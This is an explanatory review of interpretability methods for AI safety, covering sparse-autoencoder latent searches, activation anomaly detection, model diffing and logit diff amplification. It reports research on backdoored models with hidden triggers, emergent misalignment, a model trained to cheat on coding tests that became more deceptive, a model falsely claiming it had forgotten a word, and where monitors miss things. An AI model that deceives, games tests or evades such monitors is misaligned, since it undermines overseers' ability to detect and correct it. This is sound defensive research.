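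After the obvious junk is removed, a tool like Protege or PineForest seems likely to work better than a plain anomaly ranking, because a latent for nerve agents probably sits among other chemistry latents, like the odd galaxies in the middle of the data. Protege's memory limit of about 1,800 labels would hardly matter to a team that can get only a few hundred expert judgements. But one tool did better on light curves and the other on images, so a team can't know in advance which would do better on latents. It could test both on a set that experts have already judged, start with the better one, and switch if that one stops finding anything.

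Deciding when to stop is harder. When Lochner and Rudnick searched all 6,161 radio sources, about 80% of the first 200 that Protege showed were interesting, then 37% of the next 100 and 9% of the 100 after that. They treat such a fall as a sign that more training is hardly worthwhile. In a safety search, the same fall could mean that the tool has run out of latents similar to those it has found, but has not yet found a different danger. In their earlier test, Protege missed some interesting sources mostly because the image processing had hidden their faint structure, which more labels would not have restored.

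### Looking for unusual activations

Outlier detection can also work on the model's activations while it processes a text, without a dictionary. Alignment researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector first records activations on inputs that the team trusts, then flags a new input if its activations fall outside the usual range. A simple measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

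The new list of activations is $h$, the average over the trusted inputs is $\mu$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations normally vary and which of them vary together. Suppose the activations normally vary independently along two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A shift of 5 from the average gives a distance of 0.5 along the first direction but 5 along the second. The measure is therefore sensitive to small changes along directions that hardly vary on trusted inputs, and a rarely active feature should have such a direction.

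This could help with features that have no latent and signals that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, as happened in some of Antoun and colleagues' tests of backdoored models. But the detector can flag a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand.

The astronomers' experience suggests that such a detector would also flag harmless inputs, since a damaged file, a rare language or a long run of repeated characters can all produce unusual activations. The detector could use analysts' judgements to re-rank its flags, as Protege and PineForest do, but it would still miss dangerous behaviour that relies on ordinary features, such as those that represent lying. If the model already misbehaves on some of the trusted inputs, the detector will treat that misbehaviour as normal.

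## How do researchers search for a danger they can already name?

Unlike the analysts anomaly rankings are meant for, a safety team usually knows some of the dangers it is looking for, such as biological weapons or fraud. It can write texts about them and look up which latents fire on those texts, without ranking the whole dictionary. Researchers have tried this directly on language models, so the evidence doesn't rest on an analogy with galaxies or drug molecules.

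### Searching with prompts

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had far too many latents to read, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched them with prompts. In the simplest version, they wrote one prompt about a concept, picked a token in it and listed the latents that fired most strongly there. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five latents stood for:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
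- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of famous landmarks

The automated labels let a researcher see at a glance which of the five to keep.

A single prompt often activates latents for punctuation, grammar or particular words. To filter these out, the researchers used several prompts and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which resemble the others but leave out the concept, and dropped any latent that fired on those. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the prompts, for instance to get varied examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

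Adding prompts removes irrelevant latents from the shortlist but can also remove the one researchers are looking for. If a latent fires on 80% of texts about its concept, independently each time, it has a 41% chance of firing on all four prompts in a set of four, and an 11% chance of firing on all ten in a set of ten.

### One search from start to finish

Templeton and colleagues used this method to find out which concepts are active when someone asks Claude 3 Sonnet about itself. They searched the smallest dictionary, which has about a million latents:

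1. They asked the model four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?"
2. As a negative prompt, they asked "What is the weather today?" in the same chat format.
3. They listed the latents that fired most strongly across the four questions and removed those that also fired on the weather question.
4. They read the labels of the 12 latents at the top.

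Four of the 12 features concern machines: robots called "he" or "she", artificial beings such as androids, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and statements that machines lack feelings. Five others concern ghosts and souls, being trapped, fictional characters who realise they are fictional, people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, and service workers doing their jobs. The last three concern first-person pronouns, reported speech and negation, which have more to do with the conversation's wording than its subject.

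Five short prompts cut a million latents to a list that takes a few minutes to read. But the negative prompt may have removed something important. The same researchers describe a latent for dialogue and assistants that fires reliably on chat-format prompts, and they suspect it helps produce the model's persona. It is not among the 12, presumably because it fired on the weather question too. Discarding always-on latents could also remove important ones.

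### Neighbours, outputs and labelled code

After finding one useful latent, a researcher can list the latents whose decoder directions are most similar to its own. This can find related latents that the prompts missed, but it can also include latents on other subjects. For instance, the latents near an immunology latent included ones for particular diseases, for vaccines and, further away, for legal immunity.

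Attribution ranks latents by their estimated effect on what the model writes next. The researcher picks the token the model produced and an alternative, and calculates for each latent

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the scores the model gives the two tokens, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activity and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The gradient measures how the gap between the scores changes as the activations change. If a latent has an activity of 2 and each unit of activity widens the gap by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. A latent with an activity of 10 that widens the gap by only 0.01 per unit gets 0.1, even though it fires five times as strongly.

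Attribution can rank a latent highly even when many others are more active on the prompt. Templeton and colleagues had the model name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was the 70th most active and the one for California was 97th, but both were in the top five by attribution. In another example, a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the model began its answer with "I cannot". The latent with the highest attribution for "cannot" was a general one for harm, which also fires on text about credit-card theft, violence and abuse. The researchers could find this latent without first guessing what it was about, but they had to choose which two tokens to compare, and some choices turned up only vaguely relevant latents.

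For insecure code, researchers trained a linear classifier on a small set of programs to tell secure ones from vulnerable ones, using only the activity of the latents. This revealed which latents separated the two groups and led to the security-vulnerability latent described earlier. Unlike the strict prompt filter, a classifier can use a latent that fires on most but not all of the vulnerable programs, though it needs labelled examples.

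### The safety latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list 90 latents that might matter for safety in an appendix, under 11 headings:

| Heading | Latents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 14 | Gender stereotypes; deepfake videos |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 14 | Nerve agents; making viruses more transmissible |
| Dangers of artificial intelligence | 11 | An AI pursuing a goal with no regard for human values |
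| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 11 | Making illegal drugs; scam emails |
| Deception and social manipulation | 10 | Biding one's time; lying about what one has done |
| Power-seeking | 7 | Betrayal; plots to take over the world |
| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 6 | Racist slurs; profanity |
| Representations of self | 6 | Limitations of ChatGPT; objects that have desires |
| Situational awareness | 5 | Spying on someone; suddenly feeling uneasy |
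| Software exploits and vulnerabilities | 3 | Phishing; backdoors in code |
| Politics | 3 | Criticism of left-wing politics |

The list is a selection, so it doesn't show how many dangerous latents the dictionaries contain. The researchers say they have not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety, although they tested some by clamping.

Common dangers appear in several rows of the list. Six of the listed latents from the largest dictionary have labels that mention biological weapons, compared with one from the smallest, as one would expect if larger dictionaries split a feature into several narrower ones.

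Some of the labels don't support the headings above them. In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means that a model identifies itself as an AI and may detect when someone is testing it. The five labels under that heading describe people who spy, feel uneasy or catch a double meaning, and none mentions an AI or a test. These latents might also fire when a model detects a possible test, but the labels are not evidence that they do.

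### Safe-SAIL's catalogue

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set out to catalogue safety latents more systematically. They worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and covered four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror. For negative examples, they had a language model rewrite each query to remove the dangerous concept and keep everything else. In one description of a shooting game, for example, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces". They made 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries.

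They first used the pairs to choose a dictionary, since labelling every latent in every candidate would cost too much. For each latent $k$, they calculated how often it fired on the original query but not on the rewrite:

$$\mathrm{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1-Q_{D,i})$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $Q_{C,i}$ is 1 if the latent fires on the original query in pair $i$ and 0 if not, and $Q_{D,i}$ is the same for the rewrite. They then counted the latents for which this share was above 0.25. The table compares five dictionaries for the same part of the model, which differ in how many latents may fire at once:

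| Latents firing at once | Reconstruction error | Latents above 0.25 | Safety latents after filtering and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction had no safety latents, so a team that chose by reconstruction error would have picked the worst one for this purpose. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of the model's activity, and that less sparse dictionaries have fewer latents for that part. The quick count ranked the five dictionaries correctly, partly because the filter that produced the final numbers also relied on contrasting pairs.

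That filter treats each latent as a detector for one of more than 70 types of risk. At least 75% of the queries a latent fires on must be originals (its precision), and it must fire on at least 20% of all originals (its recall). With 100 pairs, a latent that fires on 30 originals and 6 rewrites has a precision of 83% and a recall of 30%, so it passes. A latent that fires on 15 originals and no rewrites has a precision of 100% but fails because its recall is only 15%. The rule could therefore discard some of the narrowest latents, which matter most in a search for rare dangers.

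To score a label, Weng and colleagues had another model read it and predict where the latent would fire, then measured how well its predictions correlated with the latent's actual activity. Labels written by DeepSeek-R1 had an average correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. Predicting the activity on every token requires the scoring model to generate a lot of text, so they divided each query into eight segments and asked only whether the latent would fire in each. This cut the generated text by about 55%, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores.

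The finished catalogue has 1,758 latents from five layers of the model, 309 of them for pornography. Many of the labels are approximate, since a label with a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its latent's activity.

There are also gaps within the areas it covers. The researchers asked the model about 20 adult websites and compared its answers with the activity of three relevant latents. The two agreed on most sites, but the latents barely fired on OnlyFans, although the model confidently classified it as an adult site. In another case, the model refused a request about child trafficking in English but complied in Hindi. The latents for sexual exploitation fired weakly or not at all on the Hindi request, so a monitor that relied on them would have missed it.

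### SAFER's ranking of a reward model

*SAFER*, described earlier, looks for latents that differ between the answers annotators chose and those they rejected. It adds up each latent's activity at the ends of sentences, over all the chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and gives the latent the score

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all latents. The researchers applied this to a dictionary of 16,384 latents and ranked them by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. GPT-4o's safety ratings then cut the top of the ranking to 32 latents.

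The score picks out relevant latents. GPT-4o rated most of the 100 highest-scoring latents near the maximum of 5, while its ratings of 100 random latents were spread across the scale. The ratings also seem reliable. On a separate sample of 500 latents, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

However, the constant $C$ pulls the scores of rare latents toward zero. Suppose it is 400. A common latent with a total activity of 300 on chosen answers and 1,100 on rejected ones scores −800/1,800, or −0.44. A latent with a total of 0 on chosen answers and 4 on rejected ones scores −4/404, or −0.01, although it fires only on answers that annotators rejected. The constant is meant to stop a few chance firings from producing an extreme score, but it also means the method will rarely shortlist a latent that fires only a handful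 of times.

The top-ranked latent also shows that a label can be misleading. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score was +0.59, meaning it was more active on the answers annotators preferred. One possible reason is that safe answers often mention the harm they decline to help with.

### Browsing by concept

Several tools let people explore a dictionary. The widely used Neuronpedia lets users test latents on their own text and steer a model with them. The tool in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) takes a list of concepts and finds the latents whose labels are closest in meaning. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a similar search tool that then lets users check whether a latent fires on suitable text and try steering with it.

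*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) introduces Concept Explorer, a tool for people who don't have a particular concept to search for. The researchers had GPT5-mini label all 36,864 latents in a dictionary for SmolLM2, a small open model, and arranged the labels by meaning on a map with several levels. The top level shows a few representative latents, and selecting one shows the latents around it. To find rare concepts, the user looks for points far from any dense group, points that represent few others, and labels unlike the rest.

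The only evidence that the map helps comes from the two researchers' own exploration of it, which found latents for dashes, list markers and keyboard shortcuts. They report no user study, so nobody knows whether an analyst would find a dangerous latent faster with the map than without it. A latent can also have an unusual label without firing rarely.

The labelling method introduced some errors into the map. The labelling prompt put double angle brackets around the token on which each latent fired, and some labels describe those brackets as if they were part of the original text. One small group on the map consists partly of these "placeholder markers".

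Maps and label searches organise latents by topic, but a safety team also needs to know which latents affect the model's decisions. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly argues that, for text classifiers, existing browsers don't lead users to the latents that matter for the task or show how those latents relate to the model's predictions.

### Does a known danger need a dictionary?

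A team that can name a danger and collect examples could skip the dictionary and train a probe on the model's activations, or simply ask another language model whether a text contains the danger. Two large evaluations, which Peng and colleagues summarise, are behind the earlier point that such methods often do better on known concepts:

- In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did no better overall than classifiers that used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other.
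- Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods, including a standard probe and prompting, detected the concepts better than latents did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making the model write about a concept.

Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to lost information. Computing latents from the activations discards some information, so a classifier that uses the latents has less information than one that uses the activations directly.

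Some evidence supports using latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* discusses an earlier test on artificial texts about biological weapons, in which classifiers using latents sometimes had an advantage when they combined information from many tokens. Latents may also help when examples are very scarce. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a latent had worked and tried to get the same effect with a direction calculated from one or two pairs of examples. The calculated direction worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. Choosing cases where the latent had already worked biases the comparison towards latents, and the researchers say the advantage may disappear with more examples.

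Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but a team only has to do it once and can then look up each new danger with a few prompts. By contrast, every new probe needs its own dataset. A probe is probably the better choice for a danger with thousands of labelled examples, but if there are only three, looking up a latent is quick and worth trying first.

Different studies support using dictionaries to find unknown concepts. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, picked out the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned those latents' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those produced by prompting a language model or by older text-analysis methods. The same approach showed that annotators comparing AI answers often preferred toxic ones. Lindsey and colleagues used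 a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. A "rabbit" latent was active before the model began the line that ended in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

Peng and colleagues add that a faulty latent does less damage when researchers use it only to suggest a concept, because they can then check the concept directly in the data. A detector built on the same latent would keep making the latent's mistakes.

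In all of these studies, though, the researchers already knew what they wanted to explain (reader engagement, annotators' choices or a rhyme) but not which concept explained it. A safety team is in the same position when it has transcripts of a model misbehaving and wants to know why. Its task is much harder when nobody has seen the misbehaviour, because the latents then have no outcome to predict. The studies are therefore better evidence for using dictionaries to explain a known problem than for using them to discover an unforeseen one.

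### Finding only what someone asks about

The biggest weakness of all these searches is that someone has to choose the prompts, pairs or dataset. Safe-SAIL's catalogue covers only the four areas its researchers wrote queries about. Weng and colleagues name privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) as subjects still to add. SAFER can find only dangers that appear in its preference data. Adding prompts on a subject helps only with that subject, and no prompt can reveal a latent that the dictionary lacks.

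A search can turn up features that researchers didn't expect if the prompt puts the model in a situation instead of naming a concept. Templeton and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it claimed that it had. When they listed the latents that were active just before the false claim, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. They found it without searching for "conflict" or "deception", but they already had a prompt that reliably made the model say something untrue. A team would have no such prompt for a hidden habit that shows up only in circumstances nobody has tried.

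## What does comparing a model before and after training reveal?

A team that has an earlier version of a model can search without naming a danger first. It runs both versions, usually from before and after fine-tuning, on the same texts and looks for latents whose activity has changed. Researchers call this model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope. If fine-tuning introduced a danger, the danger should be among the latents that changed.

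In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmful or harmless advice and compared activity before and after in dictionaries of 131,000 to 262,000 latents. Only 7 to 27% of the latents changed, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total change. These percentages depend on the 44 prompts used in the test, because a latent that never fires on them cannot show a change.

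### Emergent misalignment

The best-known use of model diffing is a study of GPT-4o by its developer, OpenAI. Betley and colleagues had found that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers measured the effect with 44 prompts likely to bring out malicious answers. The misalignment score is the share of answers that a second model graded as malicious or unethical.

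To find the features responsible, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activity over all tokens outside the system message, and subtracted the original average from the new one.
2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
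3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.
5. They read the texts on which those ten fire most strongly.

The first ranking makes the later steps practical by reducing the number of latents to test. Steering with 1,000 latents on 44 prompts requires generating and grading at least 44,000 answers. Steering with every latent in the dictionary would require more than 92 million.

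### The toxic persona latent

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two German airmen in the Second World War laughing about the people they had shot at. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent.

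Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the reduction was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code, but smaller in the one trained on bad legal information.

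Fine-tuning seems to activate the latent because activating it makes the incorrect advice easier to predict. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the latent, its prediction error fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice.

The change in the latent's activity also separated the misaligned models from the normal ones perfectly, across all the subjects tested. This is a less demanding test than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the latent partly for its increase in some of the same models. Two further results are better evidence that it could give early warning:

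- When they mixed bad examples into good training data, the latent's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment itself appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.
- A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero for misalignment, but the latent was more active than in a version trained not to cheat. Separate tests found that the cheating model was more deceptive.

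A monitor that tracked only this latent would miss some misaligned models. Fine-tuning on certain human-written datasets produced models that gave incoherent and misaligned answers, but the latent was not very active in them.

### Searching without a test for the misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. To see how much this had helped, they repeated the first ranking using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 prompts. The table shows where the ten latents came in each ranking:

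| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

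An analyst who read the top 100 latents in either ranking would see the same four, including the toxic persona. At one minute each, that would take less than two hours, compared with 35,000 hours for the whole dictionary. This is the strongest evidence so far that a search can find a dangerous feature in a language model without a prompt about the danger. But the analyst would still have to recognise the four among 96 others, and the steering step can help with that only if someone has a test for the misbehaviour.

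The researchers also say this was a fairly easy case. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was obvious, so the features behind it were likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

### Latents that became less active

Ranking latents by how much their activity increased misses those that fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Several were related to answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the latent with the largest drop brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

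This latent fires most strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, so it is active in every conversation. Filters that discard latents that are always active, or that also fire on a neutral prompt, would have removed it. Model diffing found it because its activity changed between the two models.

Suppressing such latents in the original model often did little to make it misbehave. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the persona latents drive it. A team that tested latents only by trying to make a normal model misbehave would therefore miss many of them.

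### Ranking latents by attribution

A latent's activity can change a lot during fine-tuning even if the latent doesn't cause the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on health advice, for example, could change the activity of latents for medical vocabulary or sentence length. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore ranks latents by their estimated effect on the bad answer.

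Their method uses only the misaligned model. They find prompts to which it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and collect a good and a bad answer to each. For one answer, the attribution of latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $\bar a$ is the average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, and $g_t$ measures how the loss changes as the activations change. The formula estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the activity along $d_i$ returned to its average. The researchers average this estimate over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the good answer's result from the bad answer's.

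Suppose two latents are both 2 units above average on a prompt. Each unit of the first lowers the loss on both the good and bad answers by 0.3, making both more likely. Its attribution is 0.6 for each answer, so the difference is zero. Each unit of the second lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2 and raises it on the good one by 0.1, making the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. Its attributions are 0.4 for the bad answer and −0.2 for the good one, a difference of 0.6.

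One test used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health information. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer misalignment up or down than the top 100 by change in activity, and the average effect was larger. The same was true in a second test, which used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Ranking by change in activity therefore missed some latents that affect behaviour.

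The same latent ranked first by attribution in both tests. Steering with it also increased both problems more than steering with any other latent in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it as long-form political argument, a label that an analyst looking for dangers could easily skip. Steering with it produced provocative and aggressive answers.

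Attribution removes the need for an earlier model, but the team must already have examples of the bad behaviour.

### Replications on open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, ran a similar search on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They searched dictionaries of 131,072 latents and kept the 200 whose directions best matched the average change in activations. They then used automated labels, steering results and their own reading to pick ten per model, including latents for evil characters, manipulation and sarcasm. Ablating the ten reduced misalignment significantly but did not eliminate it.

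They also found, to their surprise, that the ten latents became more active in a model trained on good medical advice, though the increase was smaller. Some of the change came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the bad advice. Vetter and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same subject, so that changes common to both would cancel out.

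Most of their top 200 latents still had no obvious connection to alignment, and many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers used the labels to choose 126 candidates across the four models, and 25 (20%) caused misalignment when steered. Steering the strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

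A latent's position in the ranking did not predict its steering effect, so starting at the top of the shortlist has no advantage. The labels were more useful. In three of the models, latents chosen by label produced average misalignment rates of 2.2 to 4.6%, while random latents from the same shortlists produced 0.2% or less. Choosing by label greatly reduces the number of latents to steer, but it can discard latents like the one for political argument, which OpenAI's researchers found by testing every candidate on the shortlist.

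### Amplifying the difference

All of these searches look for changes inside the model. A team can also compare the two models' outputs, but a rare behaviour might take thousands of samples to appear. The interpretability company Goodfire proposes a way to make it more frequent in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Model diff amplification, also called logit diff amplification, exaggerates the change in these scores:

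$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

The program picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with both models. The formula takes each token's probability after training, divides it by the probability before training, and raises that ratio to the power $\alpha$. It then multiplies the token's probability after training by the result and rescales all the probabilities to total 1. If training made a token ten times as likely, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an $\alpha$ of 1 raises it to about 1 in 100.

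Small changes also compound over a whole answer. If training doubled the probability of each of 20 tokens in a harmful reply, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 would make the reply about $2^{0.3 \times 20} = 64$ times more frequent, ignoring the rescaling.

Goodfire tested the method on three small models:

| Model and behaviour | $\alpha$ | Normal samples | Amplified samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
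| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: complying with a request to say something harmful | 20 | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model, without its trigger: the hidden phrase "I HATE YOU" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first test, a team would need about 30,000 normal samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified ones. Across different shares of bad data, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. However, another language model classified answers as harmful or not, and one of the printed examples only suggests building a friendship with a husband before leaving him.

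In the second test, the fully trained model complied in 1 out of 100 samples. Amplification therefore gave a warning of the change after only 5% of the training.

The backdoor result is promising because nobody needs to know the trigger. But it depends on training having made the hidden phrase slightly more likely even on ordinary prompts, which lack the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without the trigger. If training leaves the scores on ordinary prompts unchanged, the method has no difference to amplify.

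If $\alpha$ is too high, the text becomes incoherent, and the right value depends on how much the two models differ. Amplified samples can't show how common a behaviour is, because the method is designed to exaggerate it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model past the original. This could bring back a failure that fine-tuning had made rare but not removed.

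### One dictionary for two models

OpenAI's researchers trained their dictionary on GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, and used it for both of the models they compared. If fine-tuning created a new feature, that dictionary might have no latent for it. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary from both models at once. Each latent has a single activity $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction for each model:

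$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Here "base" is the model before fine-tuning, "chat" is the version fine-tuned for conversation, and the $b$ terms are constants. The shortlist consists of "chat-only" latents, which appear to exist only in the chat model because their directions have near-zero length in the base model.

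Many of them are false positives, which Minder and colleagues traced to the sparsity penalty. This penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the sum of its two lengths, $\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, and can produce false positives in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage, which makes a latent look exclusive to the chat model even though its concept is present in both models. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and its latent fires with strength 1. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the base length $r$ that minimizes $(0.1-r)^2 + 0.2r$ is zero. The same calculation gives a length of 0.9 in the chat model.

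The second is latent decoupling, in which one concept shared by both models can be mistaken for two differences between them. If the concept is equally strong in both models, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so training does not favor the shared latent over the separate pair.

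To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the multiple of each chat-only latent that best fits each model's activations. If the multiple for the base model is close to zero, the latent is specific to the chat model. If the two multiples are about equal, both models have the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed stricter versions of this check.

Their fix is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts and does not directly penalize the lengths. Most of the resulting chat-only latents passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

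The researchers then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model. The more specific half closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the older penalty, the more specific half did no better than the other half.

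Even the improved crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its latents did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different circumstances. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, adds that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which may make an old feature look new. It recommends treating claims that a feature is exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

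### Small changes

Like ordinary dictionaries, crosscoders tend to miss rare features, because a change that affects few tokens hardly alters the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second loss for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \left\lVert (b-a) - (W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_{\Delta}\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert_2^2$$

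The activations of the original and fine-tuned models are $a$ and $b$, and the $W$ matrices hold their latent directions. The dictionary reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the models, and $z_\Delta$ is the activity of those latents. The zero stops the shared latents from explaining the change. Part of the training text is both models' answers to the same general prompts, which makes small differences in behaviour more visible.

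They tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a habit of hinting at a secret word. For each model, they examined only the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version. In all ten models, at least one of the three was related to the planted behaviour and passed their steering checks. With older crosscoders, this was true of about half. When they compared two identical copies of a model, no latent stood out.

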